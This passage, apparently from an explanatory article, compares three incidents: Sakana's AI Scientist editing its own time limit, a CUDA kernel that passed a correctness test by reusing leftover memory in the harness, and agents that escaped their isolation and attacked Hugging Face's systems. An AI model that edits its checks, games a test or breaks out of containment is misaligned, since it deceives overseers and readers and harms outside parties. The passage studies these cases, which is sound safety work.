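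The Anthropic result doesn't apply directly to either Sakana system, because neither trained its models on the score. It matters more for anyone who uses Sakana's archive as training data, and for the later teams that train models on kernel speed.

METR's judgement bears on a different argument, the comforting thought that a system interested only in its score will stay near its score.

| | The AI Scientist's timeout edit | The idle CUDA kernel | The Hugging Face attack |
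|---|---|---|---|
| What the program reached | A file it was supposed to edit | Leftover memory in the harness's own process | Another company's systems |
| Who bore the cost | Sakana's researchers | Readers who believed the speedups | Hugging Face, an outside company |
| Known barrier | A time limit, with no known instruction against changing it | A correctness test | Isolation that was supposed to contain the agents |
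| Evidence about purpose | The model's text mentions the time limit | None published | METR's study of the agents' reasoning and behaviour |

The attack in the third column shows that a motive as ordinary as curiosity about a scorer can lead to a break-in if the system has the skill and the barriers fail. This greatly weakens one common reason for not worrying about the Sakana cases, which was that the programs were only trying to finish their experiments or pass their tests. The attack doesn't show that The AI Scientist was heading toward something similar in 2024, because the agents in the third column were far more capable than those in the first two and were working on a task that called for hacking.
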